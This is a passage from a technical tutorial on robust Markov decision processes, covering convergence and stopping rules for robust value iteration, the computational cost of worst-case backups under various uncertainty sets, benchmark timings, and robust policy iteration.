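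### Updating one state at a time

A full sweep computes every new value from the old ones. A program can instead update one state at a time and use each new value immediately in later updates. This converges to the same fixed point, with the same error bound if we count rounds instead of sweeps, where a round ends once every state has been updated at least once.

Let $e$ be the largest error at the start of a round. Updating a state leaves its error at no more than $\gamma e$, because the values it depends on have errors of at most $e$. This also holds for later updates in the round, since no update can raise an error above $e$. Each state is updated at least once per round, so every error is at most $\gamma e$ by the end. The bound holds for any order of updates, but a state that is never updated keeps its error.

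The order of updates can greatly affect the actual speed. If a process passes through 100 states in a fixed sequence and never goes back, updating the states from last to first gives every value exactly in one round. Full sweeps need 100 rounds, as do rounds that update from first to last. Order helps much less in the tiger example. If the group always updates the extinct state first, the extant value stays exactly one sweep ahead of the earlier table. But the extinct value depends only on itself, so reducing the error to 0.001 in both states still takes 88 rounds.

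The stopping rule still works if every round updates the states in the same order, because a whole round is then a contraction with factor $\gamma$. If the program picks states in an irregular order, a small change in the latest state's value doesn't show that the other values have settled. The program should then run one ordinary sweep over all the states and measure the changes in that sweep.

Buffet and Aberdeen (2004), in *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, go further and update only the states that matter for a given starting point. Their agent minimises the total undiscounted cost of reaching a goal, and each transition probability is given only as an interval. The algorithm simulates journeys from the start. In each state it takes the action that currently looks best, updates only that state against the worst distribution, and moves on.

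The worst distribution is unsuitable for simulating the move because it may give probability 0 to a state that the real process can reach, and the agent would then never learn what to do there. Buffet and Aberdeen therefore simulate with a distribution from the interior of the transition set, which gives every possible next state a positive probability. They prove that the values converge, with probability 1, in every state that an optimal policy could reach under some model in the set. The method tends to find good policies early but can be slow to converge, because the simulation seldom visits states reachable only through rare transitions.

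Their proof needs conditions that the discounted case does not:

- Some policy is certain to reach a goal eventually. (For the worst-case cost to be finite, this has to hold whatever nature picks.)
- Every step before the goal has a positive cost.
- The initial guess doesn't overestimate the cost from any state, and it is 0 at the goals.

### What goes wrong without a discount?

Many planning problems have no natural discount. An engineer who wants a robot to reach its charging station may care only about the probability that it gets there, however long it takes. The backup for this problem sets the value of the goal to 1 and uses

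$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$$

everywhere else. The rule for constants now reads $B(V+c)=BV+c$, so the proof only shows that a sweep doesn't push two estimates further apart.

The lack of a discount sometimes makes little difference to convergence. In the small map from PRISM, moving south is the better action on the first two sweeps, but moving east is better from the third sweep on. Going east leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes it to a neighbouring state with value 0.46. Because the agent may leave the starting state, the error there is multiplied by 0.4 on every sweep, much as a discount would shrink it. The state's value rises from 0.436 to 0.4504, then to 0.4562, and converges to 0.46.

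Trouble starts when nature can prevent the process from leaving. Take a single state with one action. Each step leads to the goal with probability $p$ and back to the same state otherwise, and the transition set lists two distributions, one with $p=0$ and one with $p=0.5$. The backup is

$$V_{\text{new}}=\min\big\{V,\;0.5+0.5\,V\big\}.$$

For any $V$ from 0 to 1, the second number is at least as large as the first, so the backup returns $V$ unchanged and every such $V$ is a fixed point. The true guaranteed probability is 0, because nature can choose $p=0$ at every step. Iteration that starts from 1 stays there, so its last change is 0 even though its error is 1.

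With a discount of 0.99, the stopping rule works from the same start. The first sweep lowers the value from 1 to 0.99, and the rule multiplies the change of 0.01 by 99, which gives exactly the true error of 0.99. The multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and at $\gamma=1$ the last change no longer bounds the error.

Starting from 0 gives the right answer in this example, and generally does when an agent maximises the probability of reaching a goal, because $t$ sweeps from 0 compute the probability it can guarantee within $t$ steps. For total losses, 0 can be the wrong start. Suppose an agent can wait at no loss or finish a job at a loss of 1, so that $V_{\text{new}}=\min\{V,1\}$. Every value from 0 to 1 is again a fixed point. If the agent may wait forever, the right answer is 0. If the job has to get done, so that endless waiting counts as an infinite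 loss, the right answer is 1, and iteration has to start at 1 or above. The backup is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to decide what loss to assign to an endless loop.

Even with the right start, stopping when the last change is small can leave the estimate far from the true value. Suppose an agent reaches its goal by throwing 20 heads in a row, and each throw comes up heads with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. It can keep trying indefinitely, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Starting from 0, the first sweep gives a value of 0.5 to the state one head short of the goal. The second gives 0.25 to the state before it, and the tenth gives about 0.00098 to the state ten heads short. No other value changes on that sweep, so a program with a threshold of 0.001 stops there. Its estimate for the starting state is still 0, but the true value is 1. Getting within 0.001 of the true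 value would take roughly 14 million sweeps.

Stopping when the last backup barely changes the values is nevertheless common. Buffet and Aberdeen stopped robust value iteration this way in their experiments, with a threshold of 0.001. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) report in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the PRISM software uses a similar test and can stop too early, with a wrong result.

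Small errors in the model can be just as misleading. PRISM gives an example in which an agent reaches its goal with probability at least $\epsilon$ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. For any $\epsilon$ above 0, the agent is certain to arrive eventually, but at $\epsilon=0$ the guaranteed probability drops to 0. Whether a transition's probability can be 0 therefore matters more here than its exact value. Fixing the number of steps or adding a discount removes this jump.

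### Bounds from both sides

A sound stopping rule needs a lower bound $L$ (here not the loss) and an upper bound $U$ on the true value. The backup is monotone, so applying it to a valid bound gives another valid bound. The program can therefore update both bounds and stop when the gap between them is small enough. In the example with 20 heads, the upper bound stays at 1 while the lower bound rises slowly from 0. The gap is still large after ten sweeps, so the program continues.

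But the upper bound may get stuck above the true value. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can move back and forth between two states for no reward, or leave from one of them and collect a reward of 1. The true value is 1 in both states. If the upper bound starts at 5 in both, the backup assigns 1 to leaving and 5 to moving to the other state. It takes the larger value, so the bound stays at 5 forever.

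The cause is a loop in which the agent can stay indefinitely without earning any reward. Each state in the loop gets its high bound from another state in the loop, and nothing outside the loop supports that bound. A set of states and actions that allows such endless movement is called an end component.

The remedy comes from earlier work on ordinary MDPs. The program merges all the states of such a loop into one and keeps only the actions that leave the loop. To represent staying forever, it adds one action that ends the process with no further reward. In the example, the merged state's only actions are leaving for a reward of 1 and stopping for 0, so its upper bound falls to 1 after a single backup. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that merging doesn't change the true values and leaves the backup with only one fixed point.

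The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Merge the loops that earn no reward.
2. Find the states with infinite value by analysing which states can reach which others. For the rest, start the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at some number that is certainly large enough, such as a cautious estimate of the number of steps to the end times the largest reward per step.
3. Apply the worst-case backup to both bounds.
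4. Repeat the third step until the bounds in the starting state differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

A safe initial upper bound can be enormous, so one implementation tries a smaller guess and checks it. If a backup doesn't raise the guess in any state, later backups can't raise it either. Those backups converge to the single fixed point, so the guess is a valid upper bound.

Merging is safe only if nature can't influence which loops exist. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore assume "constant support", which means that all the distributions in a transition set give positive probability to the same next states. Nature can then change how likely each transition is, but not whether it is possible. The interval from 0.5 to 0.6 for the coin satisfies this condition, but the list of 0 and 0.5 in the one-state example does not.

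Without constant support, two states in the same loop can have different values. Suppose that from state A the agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.5, or move to state B. From B, nature either sends it back to A or keeps it in B. The agent can guarantee a value of 0.5 from A but only 0 from B, because nature can keep it there forever. Merging the two states would wrongly give B a value of 0.5.

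For such cases, the program has to work out what the agent can still force when nature tries to keep it in the loop. In the one-state example, no action forces an exit, so the upper bound drops to 0, the value of never reaching the goal, and meets the lower bound at once. If each transition set is a polytope (the convex hull of finitely many distributions), Meggendorfer and colleagues give a general procedure of this kind for maximising total reward and for reaching a goal at the lowest cost. For minimising total reward, they may have to check every possible combination of supports, and there can be exponentially many. They conjecture that this is avoidable.

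Constant support also guarantees that a worst kernel exists, provided the transition sets are closed. In a modified version of one of their examples, an agent faces an accident with probability $p$ at each step, reaches safety with probability $p^2$, and otherwise stays where it is. Nature picks $p$ from a range that starts at 0. The total probability of an accident is then

$$\frac{p}{p+p^2}=\frac{1}{1+p}$$

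for every $p$ above 0, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks. At $p=0$ nothing ever happens and the probability is 0. Nature can get as close to 1 as it likes but never reach it. Taking the convex hull doesn't help. A finite list of distributions has no such problem, because nature then has an optimal choice that it can repeat on every visit.

To test how much extra computation the guarantee requires, Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their program with PRISM on four standard models, after adding intervals to them. Their program ran until its two bounds were within a millionth of each other, while PRISM stopped when its values barely changed.

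| Model | States | Time with two-sided bounds (s) | Time with PRISM (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

The two-sided program updates twice as many values per sweep and must run until the slower bound converges, but it never took much more than twice as long and was faster on two of the models. Implementation details probably explain part of the difference, both where it was slower and where it was faster. The two programs agreed on every result, so PRISM's less reliable test did no harm on these models. The experiment is good evidence that a guarantee can be added without making the running time impractical, but it doesn't measure how often planners get wrong answers without one.

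### Long-run averages

An agent can minimise the average loss per step over an infinite run instead of the total loss. This criterion gives no extra weight to early steps, so differences that matter can have no effect on it. Tigers that face a yearly extinction probability of at least 0.06 eventually die out, and every year after that has a loss of 1. The long-run average loss is therefore 1 whether or not the group manages them.

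The criterion becomes informative if extinction is reversible. Suppose that the group tries to reintroduce tigers after an extinction and succeeds with probability 0.1 each year, whichever action it takes. Under management, the population is extinct in 37.5 per cent of years in the long run, and the average loss is $0.375+0.625\times0.35$, or about 0.594. If the group does nothing, the worst-case average is $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or about 0.667, so managing has the better guarantee.

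Robust value iteration can find this average if the agent leaves out the discount and divides the total after $t$ sweeps by $t$. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best guaranteed average whenever the transition sets are polytopes, or are closed and have constant support. However, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. In the modified tiger example, the extant state's total after 20 sweeps from zero is 9.94, which gives an average of 0.497 instead of 0.594. Getting the error below 0.001 takes nearly 2,000 sweeps.

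The changes in the last sweep are far more informative. Without a discount, if one sweep raises every value by at least $m$ and at most $M$, all later sweeps do too, so the long-run average must lie between $m$ and $M$. The twentieth sweep raises the extant value by 0.587 and the extinct value by 0.605, which determines the average to within 0.02.

These bounds are always valid, but they don't always converge. If a process alternates between a step with loss 0 and a step with loss 1, every sweep leaves one value unchanged and raises the other by 1, although the average loss is 0.5. Giving every action the same small chance of staying put removes the alternation without changing the average. Models with separate regions that the agent can't leave are harder, because each region may have its own average, and a single pair of bounds can't then converge to all of them.

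Meggendorfer and colleagues review earlier work on parts of this problem. They report that Wang and coauthors gave a value iteration method in 2023 for models in which every policy leads to a single recurring set of states, but without a stopping rule. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille proved convergence for a broad class of transition sets in the same year and left the stopping rule as an open question. In 2024, Chatterjee and coauthors developed a policy iteration method that handles models with more than one recurring set. It first writes out the whole game between the agent and nature, giving nature one move for each extreme point of each transition set. The number of extreme points can be exponential when the sets consist of intervals.

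Under constant support, Meggendorfer and colleagues supply the missing stopping rule by turning averages into total rewards. For every region in which the agent can stay forever, the program computes bounds on the best average available there. It then merges the region into one state and adds an action that ends the process and gives that average as a one-time reward. This action represents staying in the region forever. The two-sided algorithm can then solve the remaining problem of reaching the best region.

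They compared this method with the earlier ones on grids in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. On a 10-by-10 grid with separate regions, the older policy iteration program took 26 seconds and theirs took less than one. On a 15-by-15 grid, the older program hit the 15-minute time limit and theirs finished in 2 seconds. Theirs also solved a 100-by-100 grid in 12 seconds. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the older program is in Python and theirs is in Java, and the older one needs every extreme point as input. But the value iteration programs in the comparison also had an advantage, because they had no stopping rule and instead stopped when they came close to the correct answer, which the testers supplied.

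When nature can choose which transitions are possible, plain value iteration for long-run averages still converges if the transition sets are polytopes, but the error at any given sweep is unknown. Writing out the whole game gives a guarantee, but the resulting model may be exponentially larger.

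## What does one backup cost?

With known probabilities, a backup computes one expected value per action. With transition sets, it must also find the worst distribution for each action, and the time this takes depends mostly on how the modeller describes the sets. If each set is a list of five distributions, a sweep takes about five times as long. Yet even a set with hundreds of thousands of extreme points may add little more than the time needed to sort the next states.

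### Lists of distributions

Computing the expected value of $V$ under one distribution takes $|S|$ multiplications, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A finite transition set with $K$ distributions needs $K$ of these calculations, and there is one set for each of the $|S||A|$ pairs of a state and an action. A sweep therefore takes

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,K$$

multiplications. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and $K=5$, this is 50 million, against 10 million for an ordinary sweep. Picking the largest of five expected values for each pair adds only 40,000 comparisons.

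Most actions can lead to only a few states. If every distribution has at most $b$ possible next states, a program can skip the zero probabilities, and the number of multiplications falls to $|S||A|Kb$. With $b=20$, the same model needs 1 million multiplications instead of 50 million. Memory use falls from about 400 megabytes to about 8, plus space to record which state each probability belongs to. In the tiger example, the four transition sets contain five distributions with eight positive probabilities between them, so a sweep takes eight multiplications, apart from those by $\gamma$.

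An exhaustive search would have to check $K^{|S||A|}$ transition kernels. For the model with 1,000 states, this is $5^{10{,}000}$, a number with 6,990 digits. Rectangularity makes that search unnecessary, because the worst distributions for each state-action pair always combine into a kernel that nature may choose. The program finds these distributions by computing 50,000 expected values per sweep.

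The program often doesn't need to check the whole list. An action's $Q$ value under any one distribution is a lower bound on its worst case, so a loss-minimising agent can reject the action as soon as one of these values exceeds another action's worst case. At the limit values for the tigers, managing has a $Q$ value of 5.78. Once the program finds that doing nothing has a $Q$ value of 5.96 under an extinction probability of 0.2, it needn't try 0.08. Starting with the distribution that was worst in the previous sweep makes early rejection more likely.

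This shortcut also leaves a usable record of the worst kernel. A rejected action is no better than the chosen one under the distribution that led to its rejection, so at the exact values, switching to that action would not improve an ordinary planner's policy.

### Extreme points and inequalities

A list is natural when the distributions come from a few experts or rival models. It is a poor description of a range of probabilities. Suppose an action has 20 possible next states and the modeller knows only that each has a probability between 0 and 0.1. At every extreme point of this set, ten states have probability 0.1 and the other ten have probability 0. There are

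$$\binom{20}{10}=184{,}756$$

ways to choose the ten states, so a list would need 184,756 distributions for a single state and action. With 30 next states and an upper limit of 1/15, it would need about 155 million. The inequalities are much shorter: 40 bounds and the condition that the probabilities add up to 1.

For other sets, the list of extreme points is shorter than the list of inequalities. Suppose the modeller has an estimated distribution over 20 states, and nature may move a total of up to 0.02 of probability between states. If every state has an estimated probability of at least 0.02, each extreme point moves the full 0.02 from one state to another, so there are $20\times19=380$ extreme points. Describing the same set by inequalities requires one for each group of states, limiting the rise in that group's probability to 0.02. Excluding the empty group and the group of all states,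 that makes $2^{20}-2=1{,}048{,}574$ inequalities.

Extra variables can shorten such a description. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) adds one variable per state for the size of that state's deviation, so about 60 inequalities are enough for 20 states. The number of inequalities or extreme points is a poor guide to how hard the inner problem is, because a better description or a specialized algorithm may avoid most of them.

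### Sorting intervals

When every next state has its own interval of probabilities, nature's best response is to give as much probability as possible to the states with the highest loss. The result must still be a distribution in the set. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, credit Givan, Leach and Dean with a procedure from 2000 that does this without a general-purpose solver:

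1. Sort the next states from the highest value of $V$ to the lowest.
2. Give every state its lower bound, and work out how much probability is left.
3. Go down the sorted list, raising each state to its upper bound until nothing is left.

Suppose the next states have losses of 10, 4 and 1, with probability intervals $[0.1,0.5]$, $[0.2,0.6]$ and $[0.1,0.7]$. The lower bounds add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 of the probability to assign. Raising the first state to its upper bound uses 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the second.

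| Next-state loss | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |

The upper expectation is $0.5\times10+0.4\times4+0.1\times1=6.7$. Starting from the lowest loss instead gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and a lower expectation of 2.5.

This is optimal. Any other distribution in the set leaves some state below its upper bound while a state with a lower or equal loss is above its lower bound. Moving a little probability from the second state to the first can't reduce the expected loss, and repeating such moves eventually leads to the distribution that the algorithm finds.

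The probabilities can't all equal their upper bounds at once, because the bounds add up to more than 1. Rescaling the bounds to add up to 1 lowers the probability of the worst state along with the others. Here that gives an expected loss of 4.5, far below the true worst case.

For the set with 184,756 extreme points, the algorithm assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten states with the highest losses. Sorting the 20 losses takes fewer than 100 comparisons, while checking every extreme point would take more than 1.8 million multiplications, even if the program skipped the zero probabilities.

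If most actions can lead to most states, sorting the states by value once per sweep is enough for every action. For 1,000 states, the sort takes about 10,000 comparisons, which is negligible next to the 10 million multiplications in an ordinary sweep. If each action has only a few possible next states, it is usually better to sort those separately for each action.

The worst distribution depends only on the order of the values. Once the order stops changing between sweeps, a program can reuse the worst distributions and only has to check that the order still holds.

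### General inequalities

White and Eldeib's linear inequalities can express statements that intervals can't, such as "the first outcome is at least twice as likely as the second". The inner problem then becomes a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software can solve a linear program, but each sweep requires solving one for every state and action.

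Ho and colleagues (2018) note that the running time of linear-programming solvers can grow with the cube of the number of states. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2021) puts the worst case at roughly the fourth power. Doubling the number of next states could therefore make each linear program take 8 to 16 times as long to solve.

Only $V$ changes between sweeps, so the previous worst distribution still satisfies the constraints, and a solver that moves from one extreme point to the next can start there. If the values have changed little, the solver may need only a few moves, or none.

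### Sets around an estimate

When the uncertainty comes from data, a modeller usually starts with an estimated distribution $\bar p$ and allows every distribution close enough to it. The measure of closeness determines how much computation the inner problem takes and which errors the agent guards against.

An L1 ball of radius $\kappa$ contains the distributions whose absolute differences from $\bar p$ sum to at most $\kappa$. Moving probability $m$ from one state to another changes two entries by $m$ each, so nature can move at most $\kappa/2$ in total. It moves all of this to the state with the highest loss, taking it from the other states in increasing order of loss.

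An example from Ho and colleagues, restated in losses, has four next states with losses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected loss under the estimate is 2.4. With a radius of 0.6, nature can move 0.3 of the probability. It moves all 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second to the fourth, which raises the expected loss to 3.2.

A modeller could replace the L1 ball with a simpler set that allows each probability to differ from its estimate by up to 0.3. The interval algorithm then gives an upper expectation of 3.4. This set is larger than the L1 ball because it allows several states to gain 0.3 each, so it makes the agent more cautious.

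In a weighted L1 ball, changes to some probabilities use more of the radius than equal changes to others. Nature may then move probability to a state with a slightly lower loss if doing so uses less of the radius, so more than one state may gain probability. The 2018 paper removes a state from the candidates if another state has a higher loss and no larger weight, because the first state then can't gain probability. With equal weights, only the state with the highest loss remains.

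A Kullback-Leibler ball limits the relative entropy

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}$$

to some radius $\rho$. Unless the radius is large enough for nature to put all the probability on the worst states, the worst distribution has the form

$$p(s')\propto\bar p(s')\,e^{\alpha V(s')}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ shifts more probability towards states with high losses and increases the relative entropy. A program can therefore search for the $\alpha$ at which the relative entropy reaches the limit, halving the range of candidates at each step. Thirty steps narrow the range by a factor of about a billion.

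For example, if losses of 10, 4 and 1 have estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected loss is 3.7. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probabilities become about 0.35, 0.29 and 0.36, and the expected loss rises to 5.04. The relative entropy of the new probabilities with respect to the estimated ones is about 0.07, so 5.04 is the upper expectation for a ball with that radius.

With this shape, if the estimate assigns probability 0 to a next state, so does every distribution in the ball, however large the radius. An agent that has never seen a rare disaster would therefore plan as if it were impossible. An L1 ball over all states would include distributions that give the disaster positive probability.

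Contamination sets are even cheaper. They contain every mixture that puts weight $1-\epsilon$ on the estimate and $\epsilon$ on an arbitrary distribution. Nature uses the arbitrary part to send the process to the state with the highest loss, so

$$\overline E[V]=(1-\epsilon)\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')V(s')+\epsilon\max_{s'}V(s').$$

The program needs to find the maximum only once per sweep. If $\epsilon$ is the same for every state and action, the last term adds the same amount to every $Q$ value and never changes the choice of action. The problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP with the estimated probabilities and a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\epsilon)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the agent chooses as if the discount factor were 0.81. This caution can make an agent less willing to accept an immediate loss for protection, because it treats the additional risk as unavoidable and gives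 the future less weight.

The table compares these descriptions for one state and action with $b$ possible next states. The last column shows how the work grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Description of the transition set | How to find the worst distribution | Work |
|---|---|---|
| one known distribution | nothing to find | $b$ |
| list of $K$ distributions | compare $K$ expected values | $Kb$ |
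| linear inequalities | solve a linear program | about $b^3$ to $b^4$ with a general solver |
| intervals | sort, then fill from the highest loss | $b\log b$ |
| unweighted L1 ball | sort, then move probability to the worst state | $b\log b$ |
| contamination | add a multiple of the largest value | $b$ |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | search for $\alpha$ by halving | $b$ for each halving |

### When actions share a limit

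The inner problem is harder for s-rectangular sets, because nature's choice for one action can restrict its choice for another. The 2018 method handles sets that limit the total deviation across all the actions in a state. It checks whether nature can force a given expected loss $u$, rather than searching for the worst distributions directly. Nature can force $u$ exactly when it can raise every action's expected loss to at least $u$ within this limit, because every mixture of actions then has an expected loss of at least $u$. Otherwise, by the minimax theorem, some mixture has a worst-case expected loss below $u$.

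Suppose two actions lead to a loss of 1 with estimated probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and nature can raise these probabilities by at most 0.3 in total. To force an expected loss of 0.5 whichever action is chosen, nature would have to raise them by 0.3 and 0.1, which exceeds the limit. To force 0.25, it only has to raise the first by 0.05. The algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between a loss nature can force and one it can't, and converges to 0.45, where the required increases are 0.25 and 0.05.

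Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees this value, since the worst expected loss is $0.5\times(0.2+0.4+0.3)=0.45$. Always taking the first action guarantees only a loss of at most 0.5. More generally, the agent takes each action it uses with probability inversely proportional to how fast nature can raise that action's loss.

To answer these questions quickly, the program needs the smallest deviation that brings each action to any given loss. For an L1 ball, the worst expected loss is piecewise linear in the radius. In the example with four next states, it rises from 2.4 at a radius of 0 to 3.0 at 0.4, 3.6 at 1.0 and 4 at 1.8. The 2018 paper's homotopy method traces these linear segments starting from a radius of 0, where the worst distribution is the estimate itself.

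In 2026, Ho and colleagues extended this approach to other measures of deviation. For each action, their algorithm considers the distributions that reach the target loss and finds the one closest to the estimate. Apart from terms that depend on the required accuracy, a sweep takes longer than an ordinary one by a factor that grows with $\log|S|$ for weighted L1 distance, $\log|A|$ for relative entropy, and $|S|$ for weighted squared distance. The algorithm requires the total deviation to be a sum of separate deviations for each action, which excludes some s-rectangular sets, such as ellipsoids that link the errors of different actions.

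### Measured times

Early timings show why these special methods matter. In slides for *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann timed updates for an inventory problem with 200 states and 200 actions. An ordinary update took 0.04 seconds. They solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

| Set | Linear programming | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, L1 | 1.1 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
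| (s,a)-rectangular, weighted L1 | 1.2 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| s-rectangular, L1 | 16.7 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| s-rectangular, weighted L1 | 13.4 minutes | 1.2 seconds |

The improvement in the first row looks larger than it was because the 2018 paper didn't time Iyengar's earlier fast algorithm for unweighted L1 balls, on the grounds that that algorithm was a special case of the new method. For s-rectangular sets, linear programming was a fair comparison because the authors knew of no earlier fast method.

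Robustness can add even less computing time when each action has few next states. In the 2018 paper, 100 sweeps of a pendulum problem with 800 states and 50 actions took 40.5 milliseconds with known probabilities. They took 65 to 89 milliseconds with (s,a)-rectangular L1 balls, depending on the radius, and 241 to 300 milliseconds with s-rectangular sets. Linear programming took 35 to 87 seconds.

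The 2026 paper timed complete runs of robust value iteration with a discount factor of 0.99, each on a single processor thread. This selection of its results, in seconds, is for s-rectangular sets with L1 distance:

| Problem | 2026 method | Homotopy method | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| random, 100 states and 100 actions | 104 | 4,241 | 32,160 |
| inventory | 5.1 | 2.6 | 109 |
| blackjack | 78 | 30 | 1,062 |
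| taxi | 560 | 31 | 10,059 |

The new method was about 40 times faster than the homotopy method on the largest random problem, but slower on all 15 standard benchmarks, taking 18 times as long on the taxi problem. According to the paper, the homotopy method is competitive on small problems and scales less well. Size alone can't explain the taxi result, since the new method took longer on it than on any other benchmark. The number of next states is a more likely explanation. In the random problems each action can lead to 30 per cent of all states, while in the standard ones it usually leads to only a few. For a sparse model, the homotopy method is probably the better one to try first.

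Computation takes longer with relative entropy. The new method took 547 seconds on the largest random problem and about 75 minutes on the taxi problem. MOSEK, the only commercial solver in the comparison that handles logarithms directly, had numerical difficulties on both.

For intervals, Mathiesen and colleagues published a package for the Julia programming language that can use a graphics card. Sorting runs well in parallel. The package can also fill the intervals without going through the states one by one, even though each state takes what the earlier ones have left, because it first computes running totals of the gaps between the upper and lower bounds.

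In the example with losses 10, 4 and 1, the gaps are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.6 of probability is left to distribute. The gaps before each state add up to 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which leaves 0.6 for the first state, 0.2 for the second and nothing for the third. Each state receives the smaller of this amount and its own gap, so the three receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Once the program has the sums of the preceding gaps, it can fill all the intervals at the same time.

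Mathiesen and colleagues compared their package with PRISM and another program, bmdp-tool, on 35 models. The largest had 42,634 states and about 48 million transitions. On this model, 200 sweeps took:

| Program | Time (s) | Average per sweep (s) |
|---|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 | 34 |
| PRISM | 1,235 | 6.2 |
| IntervalMDP.jl, processor | 372 | 1.9 |
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics card | 30 | 0.15 |

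The two older programs ran on a single thread, while the new package could use all four processor cores. This may explain much of the new package's lead over PRISM when it ran without the graphics card. The graphics card only helped on models with more than about 25,000 transitions, because on smaller ones starting the parallel work took more time than running in parallel saved. Memory can also be a limit, since the largest model needed 4.88 of the card's 6 gigabytes.

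These times are for a fixed number of sweeps. Without a fixed horizon, the package stops once the last change is small enough, so on undiscounted problems it has the same weakness as PRISM's test.

### States made of many variables

All these methods visit every state, which becomes impractical when a state consists of many variables. Twenty true-or-false variables already give $2^{20}$ states, about a million. A Bayesian network can describe the transitions compactly by giving each variable a probability that depends on only a few others. A credal network replaces each of these probabilities with a credal set. If every variable depends on three others, one action needs $20\times2^3=160$ intervals instead of a separate transition set for each of a million states.

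The compact description doesn't make nature's problem easy, because the expected loss now contains products of probabilities that nature chooses. Suppose two pumps fail independently, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and there is a loss of 1 if exactly one of them fails. With failure probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

If $q$ is fixed, the expected loss is linear in $p$, so an end of the interval is always among the worst choices. But which end is worse depends on $q$. The expected loss is 0.68 when the two probabilities are at opposite ends and 0.32 when they are at the same end, so the worst case can't be found by choosing each probability separately. With 20 such variables, there are about a million combinations of ends for a single state and action.

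There is probably no efficient method for every case. Suppose some pairs of pumps are linked, the loss is the number of linked pairs in which exactly one pump fails, and each failure probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Finding the worst case then means dividing the pumps into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

The problem becomes easy if $V$ is a sum of terms that each depend on only one variable. The planner can then find the worst case by choosing the worst end of each interval separately, which takes 20 choices instead of a million combinations. But an exact backup usually destroys this form, because the best action depends on several variables at once. The planner can approximate $V$ with a sum of this form after each sweep, but this introduces an approximation error.

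A credal network can also link states in a way that is easy to miss. An interval specified for one assignment of values to three variables applies in all $2^{17}=131{,}072$ states with those values. If the interval stands for a single unknown probability, that probability must be the same in all of these states, so the set of kernels isn't rectangular and the backup may greatly overstate the loss.

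## Can the exact solution be found without iterating to the limit?

Robust policy iteration finds the exact robust values in finitely many rounds, while value iteration only approaches them. Each round of policy iteration replaces the current policy with a better one, and a problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies.

1. Start with any policy that assigns a fixed action to each state.
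2. Evaluate the policy by computing its exact worst-case loss $V^\pi$ from every state.
3. Improve it with one worst-case backup of $V^\pi$. In each state, switch to the action with the smallest $Q$ value, but keep the current action if it ties for the smallest.
4. Stop if no action has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose the conservation group starts with "do nothing". The worst kernel for that policy has an extinction probability of 0.2, so the loss is 6.43.

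| Round | Policy | Worst-case loss | $Q$, do nothing | $Q$, manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do nothing | 6.43 | 6.43 | 6.33 |
| 2 | manage | 5.78 | 5.96 | 5.78 |

The first round switches to managing, and the second changes nothing. The algorithm stops with the exact value, $445/77$.

To see why a round never makes things worse, let $\pi'$ be the improved policy. As before, $B$ is a full sweep and $B_{\pi'}$ is a sweep in which the agent has to follow $\pi'$. Then $B_{\pi'}V^\pi=BV^\pi\le V^\pi$. Applying $B_{\pi'}$ again and again can only lower the values further, and they converge to $V^{\pi'}$, so

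$$V^{\pi'}\le BV^\pi\le V^\pi.$$

A round therefore improves the values at least as much as a sweep from the same values would, and it multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The algorithm never returns to a policy it has improved on, so it must stop. When it does, $BV^\pi=V^\pi$, and only the robust values satisfy that equation.

The expensive step is the evaluation. With the agent's policy fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the entries on the lists. A program can solve this by policy iteration on nature's side: pick one entry per state, solve the linear equations for the resulting values, switch to the entries with the highest expected loss, and repeat. It can also use a linear program, which looks for the smallest values satisfying

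$$V(s)\ge L(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_k(s')V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every distribution $p_k$ on the list for $\pi(s)$. In their 2021 paper, Ho and colleagues found that robust policy iteration with exact evaluation did not scale even to moderately sized problems.

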